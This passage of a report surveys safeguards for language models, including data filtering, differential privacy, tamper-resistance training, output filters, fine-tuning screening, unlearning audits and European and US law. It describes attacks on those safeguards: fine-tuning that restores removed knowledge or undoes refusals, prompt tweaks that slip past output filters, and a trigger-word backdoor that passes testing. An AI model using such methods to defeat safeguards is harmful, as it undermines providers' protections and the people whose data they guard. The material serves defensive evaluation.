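Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For most of the training data, they skipped the second stage and dropped every document that the blocklist caught, about 8% of the total, because they preferred caution to precision.

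O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the standard test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that presents each option separately and compares the probabilities the model gives them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On subjects other than biology, they performed about as well as the unfiltered model.

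The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the 24,453 papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models substantially resisted this. According to the same paper, earlier defences fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, as one would expect if the models had never learned it.

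The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics cards, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good training data would be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they cover a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous information. It is unknown how much effort an attacker would need to assemble truly dangerous data, or how well an attack using it would work.

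Filtered models can also use information supplied in the prompt. When the researchers included a relevant abstract, the filtered models answered questions about it well, as the unfiltered model did. Someone who already has the right documents can therefore get around the filter, though they also need the model less.

Filtering training data doesn't seem to prevent every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that filtering works better against knowledge than against tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a model trained without those documents lacks the facts. But a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime from almost anything,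 because neither requires precise knowledge.

The models in this study were small, had no chat training and answered only test questions. The approach also doesn't help with existing models, because a developer would have to repeat the pretraining.

### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried something similar on a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to release the weights. It then tested the model in-house on exploiting real software flaws.

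| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the previous version) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3.

Moonshot probably got less from filtering than O'Brien and colleagues did because it filtered after pretraining and kept general coding tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with more post-training, so its pretraining was already complete. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that the company made its cuts in a middle stage of training and in reinforcement learning, and that both stages still included the general coding tasks.

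The other reason is that the test depends on careful reading of code, which ordinary programming work also teaches. The test gives the model a program's source code and a short hint, and asks it to take control of the program. Removing this skill would also remove much of what makes the model useful to programmers. Filtering may therefore suit subjects that depend on rare facts much better than skills that overlap with everyday work.

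### Differential privacy

Deduplication and filtering depend on finding the duplicated or sensitive text. Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any single record, so developers don't have to decide in advance which records are sensitive. It is also the only safeguard here with a mathematical guarantee.

Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. Training involves chance, so each set could produce many different models. Training is differentially private if, for every possible collection S of models,

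P(D produces a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(D′ produces a model in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values are stronger. The number δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

The value of ε limits how well an attacker can determine, through membership inference, whether a certain record was in the training set. Ignoring δ, a test that wrongly flags 1% of records outside the training set can correctly flag at most e^ε × 1% of the records in it.

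| ε | Most that any such test can flag |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 8 | no useful limit |

For comparison, the attack on Llama 2 7B described earlier flagged 17.6% of the training texts after LoRA, at the same false-alarm rate. That figure covers only one attack. To guarantee that no attack, including ones not yet invented, could flag more than 17.6%, training would need an ε of about 2.9. At ε = 8, the guarantee means very little by this measure. Such a model may still leak little in practice, but the evidence for that would have to come from testing.

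The usual method of training with differential privacy computes the update that each record would cause, shrinks any update above a fixed size, sums the updates and adds random noise. This limits how much any one record can influence the model. The noise makes the model less accurate, and handling every record separately takes more time and memory.

A differential privacy guarantee may cover each record rather than each person. If someone wrote 10 of the emails in the training set and each email counts as a record, an ε of 1 for each email weakens to an ε of 10 for all 10 together, and e^10 is about 22,000. A developer can instead count everything a person wrote as a single record, but this requires more noise for the same ε. It also doesn't cover what other people wrote about the person, so a phone number in 40 colleagues' emails gets little protection, like the repeated names in Szep and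 colleagues' financial documents.

Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in 2025, shows the same trade-off in pretraining. Google trained the whole model with differential privacy at an ε of at most 2, counting each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record. Google detected no memorization in the usual 50-token test. But the model can still learn a fact that appears in many sequences, and Google estimated that it was about as useful as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

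When differential privacy applies, nothing anyone later does with the weights, including fine-tuning on other data, can weaken its guarantee for the original records. Alignment training and most unlearning methods offer no comparable guarantee. However, differential privacy does not protect against harmful abilities, because a model learns those from patterns across many records, and differential privacy is meant to preserve that kind of learning.

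### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering the data of a model that has already been trained would mean expensive retraining, so researchers have looked for further training whose effects later fine-tuning can't undo. One method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. Another, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal signals for harmful text so that they no longer resemble the original ones, while preserving the signals for harmless text. A third, latent adversarial training, alters the internal signals to encourage unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave properly despite the changes.

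So far, independent tests have broken these defences. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments, citing two groups who found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable. They tested circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons quickly undid both versions. A company could therefore remove this defence by accident while adapting a model to its own documents, and it won't stop a deliberate attempt.

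Circuit breaking is more useful when combined with filtering. Circuit breaking made models answer badly even when the prompt contained the relevant abstract, a case where filtering alone fails. The combination also resisted several other attacks better than either method alone. But no model in the study, even with both defences, resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the documents.

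### Output filters

To block memorized text, a provider can keep a compact index of the training data and filter out any reply that shares a long enough run of words with that data. The check takes little compute, the provider can update it in a day, and it still works after a customer's fine-tuning changes the weights.

Filters that block exact matches are easy to defeat. If a filter blocked any run of 10 words from the training data, a copy of a book with every tenth word changed would never trigger it, despite containing 90% of the original words. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact match, but the models still leaked training text in slightly altered form (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). Small changes to the style of the prompt were enough to get around the filter, and sometimes the original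 prompt worked too.

Near-copies can raise the risk considerably, as the *Great Gatsby* example showed. Commercial filters also sometimes miss long exact matches, as Google's did with *Sapiens*.

A provider can loosen the filter's matching so that it catches near-copies, but it will then also block more legitimate text, such as quotations, standard contract clauses and software licences. Personal data is even harder to filter. A filter can recognize a phone number by its format, but the format doesn't show whether the number belongs to a restaurant or a private individual.

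To block harmful answers, providers use classifiers that flag requests or replies based on their meaning. O'Brien and colleagues expect these to greatly reduce successful attacks but not eliminate them. Both kinds of filter work only when people use the model through the provider's service.

### Access control

Access control is the standard security practice of checking a user's permissions before releasing information. When an assistant searches a company's files, the application puts only the documents that the user is allowed to see in the model's prompt, so a jailbreak can't extract the others. The PrivacyBench assistants, by contrast, usually had the secret in their context and had to avoid revealing it.

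The extra work is mostly administrative, because somebody has to keep the permissions correct. The method also can't help when the assistant needs a fact for one task but should leave it out of another, as with the pregnancy, which belongs in the message to the midwife but not in the one to the landlord.

Access control could also make filtered models more useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without dangerous knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could search only for trusted users. A trusted vaccine researcher would then get help that other users wouldn't. This works only if the weights, or at least the database, stay on the provider's servers.

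### Facts in a database that can be edited

The same idea applies to ordinary facts. A limited memory language model is pretrained to look facts up in a database instead of storing them in its weights. The operator can remove a fact by deleting its database entry, without retraining the model.

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (July 2026), Raeesi and Roed checked whether this works. They wrote each fact in three parts, such as "Geri Halliwell – Famous For – Spice Girls", and deleted it along with every alternative wording they had listed. They then asked the model about it with the database on and again with it off. If the model still answers correctly with the database off, the fact must be in the weights, unless the model guessed.

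Across 12,228 deletions, the model gave the deleted answer from its weights only about 13 times (0.11%), far better than most of the unlearning methods discussed earlier. With the database on, the model gave more of the deleted answers, and the number depended on what else the database contained.

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original database | about 46% | 0.7% |
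| One entry per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored only under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Similar entries with different answers added | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Reworded entries with the same answer added | about 33% | 13.6% |

In the last row, the operator might delete the entry for the capital of the United States while an entry for the seat of its government still gives Washington, D.C. The model finds the second entry and answers correctly. The model answered only a third of these questions correctly before the deletion and 13.6% afterward, so it still got about two fifths as many right. For a real deletion request, the operator therefore has to find every entry that reveals the fact, including those filed under other names.

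The audit kept the model's weights fixed, so it doesn't show whether further training would recover more of the deleted facts. The design also limits accuracy. Even before deletion, with the facts in its database, the model answered fewer than half of such questions correctly, which makes it far less capable than a commercial chatbot. The method suits facts that fit into three short parts, and it is hard to see how it could store a novel's prose or the ability to write malware.

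### Protecting a fine-tuning service

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models runs the training itself, so it can screen the data, choose the training method, add its own examples and test the result.

Screening means running a classifier over the customer's fine-tuning examples and rejecting harmful ones. It catches obvious cases, but a dataset can pass if its examples look harmless individually and teach a harmful pattern together. Limiting the size of the upload wouldn't help, because OpenAI requires at least 10 examples, and 10 were enough to undo GPT-3.5's refusals in 2023.

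The training method matters more for accidents. Besides LoRA, Guo and colleagues tested ASAM, a method that favours weights where small changes barely affect the loss. At each step, it moves the weights a short way in a direction that increases the loss and then computes the update from there, which roughly doubles the computation. The table shows attack success rates after training on harmless examples.

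| Model and number of examples | Full fine-tuning | ASAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 5,000 | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 100 | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 5,000 | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |

The paper fairly presents LoRA as protection against early damage. It presents ASAM the same way, but ASAM helped Llama only a little and made almost no difference to either model after 5,000 examples. ASAM did better on models that had received 10,000 extra safety examples beforehand. For Llama with those extra examples, attack success after 5,000 harmless examples was 49.4% with ASAM and 67.6% without it.

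A provider could also end every customer's fine-tuning job with a few safety examples, which restored refusals in the same study. This can have side effects, and in one case it lowered the score on a reading test by 10.6 points. It may also fail to remove emergent misalignment, which persisted despite training on harmless data in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

Finally, the provider can test the tuned model before the customer can use it. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company assesses each model in 13 categories, including violence, illicit advice and sensitive data, and blocks it if too many replies in any category fail. This can catch problems that data screening misses, because it checks the model's replies. But a model that misbehaves only when a request contains a certain word, like the one Qi and colleagues trained in 2023, could pass if no test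 prompt includes that word. The guide doesn't mention any test for memorized text or for judgement about what to share with whom.

None of these measures binds a person who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home.

### OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning

A provider can also stop offering fine-tuning. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning and closed it to organisations that had never used it. On July 2, it extended the restriction to organisations that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can create new training jobs until January 6, 2027.

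Soon after that, on January 14, 2027, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions will shut down, along with every model customers have tuned from them. A company that tunes GPT-4.1 just before the tuning deadline will have little more than a week to use the result.

When OpenAI closed the service, it told developers in an email that newer models follow instructions better and that prompting has become cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email, and the quoted passages don't mention safety. The company's timeline gives no reason for the closure. Safety concerns, including the attacks described in earlier sections, may have played some part in the decision, but nothing OpenAI has published on it shows that.

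Whatever the reason, the closure removes the route that researchers used to recover training text from GPT-4, email addresses from GPT-3.5 and harmful answers from both, but it doesn't change what OpenAI's models have memorized. Sawers notes that when the wind-down began, Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini and Amazon offered it for Claude, and that open-weight models were unaffected.

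## What would show that a safeguard is enough?

A test can show that a particular leak or harmful answer is rare when people with a certain kind of access use certain methods, but it can't show that a safeguard is enough against everyone. On a busy service, showing even that much can take millions of trials. A claim that data is gone from a model also needs evidence from the model's weights. Legal standards differ too. European privacy regulators ask what anyone could reasonably extract, while a German court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models produced in response to simple prompts.

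### Stating the claim and the attacker

Suppose a phone company fine-tunes a chatbot on its support chats, then trains it not to reveal customers' phone numbers. "The chatbot is safe" is too vague to test. The company could check whether ordinary users can get a customer's number out of it, or whether the numbers are still in its weights, but these questions need different tests.

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines three terms that help to separate such claims. The definitions, which Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) quotes, distinguish deliberate extraction from regurgitation, which can happen whatever the user intended. Reconstruction covers any way of getting a copy of training data from the model, including ways that bypass normal text generation. Chat logs can be used to measure regurgitation, but they are weak evidence about extraction and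 almost none about reconstruction.

| Who might get the data or harmful answer | What to test | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user | Requests sampled from real use | Accidental failures are rare |
| A determined user of the service | Repeated and adaptive prompts, with all filters on | The attacks tried rarely work on this version |
| A fine-tuning customer | The same prompts after several kinds of further training | The safeguard survives those kinds of training |
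| Someone who holds the weights | The bare model, its probabilities and its response to further training | These methods don't recover the data or ability |

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) also cautions that resisting well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

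### Running the tests

The phone company should first test the model without the safeguard. If the unprotected model never reveals a number, finding no leaks after adding the safeguard is no evidence that the safeguard works.

The test also needs a control group of people whose numbers the model has never seen, such as customers who joined after training. Suppose the tester supplies all but the last two digits of each number. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. If the model scores 4% for customers in the training data and 1% for the control group, about three percentage points come from the training data. A score of 0% over many trials would be suspicious, because a model with no information should sometimes guess right. The disputed book study lacked such a control, so nobody can say how many of its short matches were due to chance.

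The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, describe a similar comparison for data in general. An organisation produces one version of its supposedly anonymous data with a person's records and one without. If someone can infer a fact about that person only from the first version, the inference depends on those records. The equivalent test for a language model is to compare it with a retain-only model, which is trained without the records.

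The company should also test the safeguard on prompts it didn't use to choose it. If it tries 20 versions of a safeguard, each of which leaks 0.3% of the time, there is about a 64% chance that at least one version will get through 1,000 trials without a leak. Choosing that version and reporting its score from those trials would be misleading.

The next kind of evidence comes from adaptive attempts, in which testers know how the safeguard works and revise prompts that fail. A fixed list of old jailbreaks can't replace these attempts, because a developer can train a model to refuse everything on the list. ChatGPT had done well on ordinary prompts when Nasr and colleagues found the divergence attack.

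If anyone will fine-tune the model, the company should repeat the tests after fine-tuning it on harmless examples. One run isn't enough, because the training method and the choice of examples can change the result completely, as the comparison of full fine-tuning with LoRA showed.

Showing that information has been removed from a model also requires inspecting its weights. Testers can compare the model with one trained only on the data meant to be kept, using the tests from the unlearning studies, which examine probabilities, internal signals and the effects of further training.

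Privacy and safety need separate scores. A model that handles 99% of harmful requests correctly but only 61% of privacy scenarios averages 80%, the same as a model that scores 80% on both. Fine-tuning can damage a model's judgement about what to share without affecting its refusals of harmful requests, and a combined score could hide that. A third score should measure usefulness, because a model that refuses everything would do well on the other two.

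### How much do 1,000 clean trials prove?

Suppose the company runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no leaks. The true leak rate, p, could still be above zero. To find out how high it could plausibly be, take the rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

When a test finds no leaks, the upper 95% bound on the true leak rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. If the true rate were any higher than the bound, a test of that size would detect at least one leak more than 95% of the time.

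At a million similar queries a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 leaks. The real number may be zero, but this test can't rule out 3,000. Lowering the bound to one leak a day would take about 3 million trials without a leak. One leak in the original 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

The calculation also assumes that the detector catches every leak. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 0.6%. Repeated prompts are also not always independent trials. If the company sends 100 prompts 10 times each, and whether a leak occurs depends entirely on the prompt, it has effectively run only 100 trials, and the bound is about 3%.

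An average can also hide a serious risk to one person. If each of the 1,000 trials asks about a different customer, the 0.3% bound applies to customers on average. Each customer was tested only once, and one clean trial rules out only leak rates above 95%. Establishing a 0.3% bound for every customer would take 1,000 trials each, or a million in total. A company that holds the weights can test each customer with less computation by calculating the probability of each number directly, as Hayes and colleagues did for passages of training text. But that probability applies only to the prompt and decoding settings the company chose.

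Even the average is unreliable against real attackers, because they don't send a random sample of prompts. If one user in 100,000 would think of a prompt that always works, 1,000 random trials have about a 1% chance of including it. An attacker can search for that prompt, use it as often as the service allows and post it online. Nasr and colleagues' prompt multiplied ChatGPT's leak rate by 150. The same increase would raise a 0.3% leak rate to 45%.

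The bound is therefore a reasonable estimate for accidental leaks if the trials resemble real use. For deliberate attacks, repeating the same trials helps little, and a developer learns more by giving skilled testers time and a variety of methods.

### Can a provider prove that it deleted someone's data?

Someone who asks a company to delete their data usually can't run any of these tests. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that unlearning should leave evidence that the provider can show. The provider keeps the original model and the unlearned one, and compares the probabilities they give to each token of a text:

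G = average of (ln p_original − ln p_unlearned).

If unlearning makes every token 10 times less likely, G is about 2.3. G should be large for deleted data and near zero for everything else. The audit score is the probability that a randomly chosen deleted item has a higher G than a randomly chosen retained one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every deleted item has a higher G than every retained one.

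Tiwary and colleagues tested 11 unlearning methods on data about the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. They checked whether each method forgot the data, kept the model's other knowledge, produced clear audit evidence and prevented outsiders from telling whose data had been removed. None did well on all four. NPO failed only on keeping other knowledge, while RMU also let outsiders identify the deleted data.

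Where the audit evidence was weak, an extra training step pushed the average G for deleted data towards at least 6, which makes a typical token about 400 times less likely. This creates the evidence but also makes the deleted data easier for outsiders to recognize. An attacker's advantage, measured as the distance from a coin toss, ranges from 0 (no advantage) to 0.5 (perfect separation). For gradient ascent, the extra training raised it from 0.10 to 0.30.

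That is itself a privacy leak, because it reveals that the company had the person's data and that somebody probably asked for it to be removed.

To hide the signal, Tiwary and colleagues add a check. The original model drafts each answer, and the system computes G for the draft. If G is too high, the system discards the draft and tries again with the rejected content words blocked. This brought the attacker's advantage to between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method, a big improvement for the methods that leaked most, though an attacker would still do somewhat better than chance.

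However, the original model, which still contains the data, writes all the answers. The check is part of g, as defined earlier, and the unlearned model only detects forbidden text. A perfect audit score therefore shows that the provider can recognize the data it was asked to delete, which remains on its servers. The provider also computes the score, so the person who made the request has to trust the provider. On a dataset of news articles, where the deleted and retained material overlapped, the check blocked many legitimate answers, and the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

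The researchers warn against using this method on open-weight models, because someone with the weights could in theory exploit the deliberate gap to extract the data that people had asked to have deleted.

### When does European law treat a model as anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. In 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered that this depends on the model. The likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, must both be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning any person whose data was used in training.

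Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may expect tougher testing for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can access. According to the opinion, measures applied to outputs may also reduce leaks through queries without affecting direct extraction from the model. An output filter therefore does little to show that an open-weight model is anonymous.

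The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", so it doesn't settle whether a bound of 0.3% would be low enough. An average of 0.3% would still fall short if one person's data leaked easily. The opinion describes the records regulators should ideally look for, including who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, and the results. If a developer claims its model is anonymous but a regulator can't confirm from the records that the developer's measures work, the regulator may conclude that the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability rule.

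### What does the right to erasure require?

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. IAPP's *EDPB releases reports on CEF, anonymization stakeholder workshop* reports that regulators found some organisations responded to erasure requests by anonymising the data ineffectively instead of deleting it.

Trained models make such requests harder to fulfil. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft for consultation, concede that a developer can't easily delete personal data from a model after training. For sensitive data, such as health information that a developer collected by accident, they call for deletion from the dataset, resistance to extraction, output filters and constant monitoring. They suggest considering unlearning in the longer term, and say it could replace filters or retraining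 if it ever guarantees deletion. The regulators seem prepared to accept suppression for now, at least for this kind of data. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the admission but argues that the EDPB doesn't always adjust its demands to match.

People also have difficulty finding out what there is to erase. PPC Land (2026) describes a study in which Dimitri Staufer and Kirsten Morehouse let 303 EU residents check what GPT-4o associated with their names. Participants judged 45% of its top guesses correct. Accuracy was 60.8% for facts participants had made visible online and 32.2% for other facts. This gap might indicate memorization, but the two groups of facts may also differ in how easy they are to guess, and a name can be a clue to someone's language or eye colour. A control group of invented people with similar names would help separate recall from guessing.

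Across the project's surveys, 72% of participants wanted models to erase or correct data about them, and 35% asked what evidence a request would need. A data protection lawyer advised recording the exact prompts, the date, the model version, the number of queries and how stable the answers were. These details would let the company repeat the test, but a model could give the same answer every time and still be guessing.

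### Does a model contain a copy?

Copyright cases also raise the question of what a model's weights contain. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, in a case against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. According to MME (2026), the decisive point was that GPT-4 and GPT-4o could reproduce whole lyrics almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had argued that its models learn general patterns and don't store particular texts. The court found that the lyrics were in the models' parameters and that this counted as copying.

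OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

The same regional court has since applied similar reasoning to a music generator. On July 31, 2026, it ordered Suno to stop storing six musical works as parameters in its model and to stop distributing outputs that copy them, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. An output filter alone could hardly satisfy such an order, because the works would still be in the model. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect version of the original. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music*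 reports that the judgment was not yet enforceable.

US courts have given more weight to what users can get from a model. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), the judge treated regurgitation as relevant to whether Llama's outputs could harm the market for the plaintiffs' books, and found little evidence of it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). This fits the low coverage of *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B, but would poorly describe the same model's memory of *Harry Potter*. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the plaintiffs didn't allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, and the judge noted that Anthropic had used software to block such copies from reaching users. Both judges found that training on the books was fair use, but neither decided whether the weights contained a copy. The rulings therefore suggest that preventing harmful outputs helps a developer's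 defence but doesn't settle the model's legal status.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that US courts will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this the most likely result under current law but an unsatisfying policy, and they suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented Meta and Anthropic in some of these cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

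An English court reached a different result from the Munich court. Lemley and Cooper note that it found the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. Some researchers also want a clearer separation between the technical and legal questions. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that studies often fail to distinguish memorization, a property of a model, from copying in the legal sense. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, worries that lawyers on both sides cite extraction studies written to expose privacy risks. For privacy, one leaked medical record can be a serious failure even if extracting it took thousands of attempts, whereas Lemley and Cooper's test would give that difficulty much more weight.

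Their test would be easy to apply to a clear case like *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B. In harder cases, the result depends on whose access counts. If a court considers only users of a hosted service, a good filter could help show that a memorized book isn't a copy. If it considers someone who holds the weights, or a customer who can fine-tune the model, the filter matters much less.
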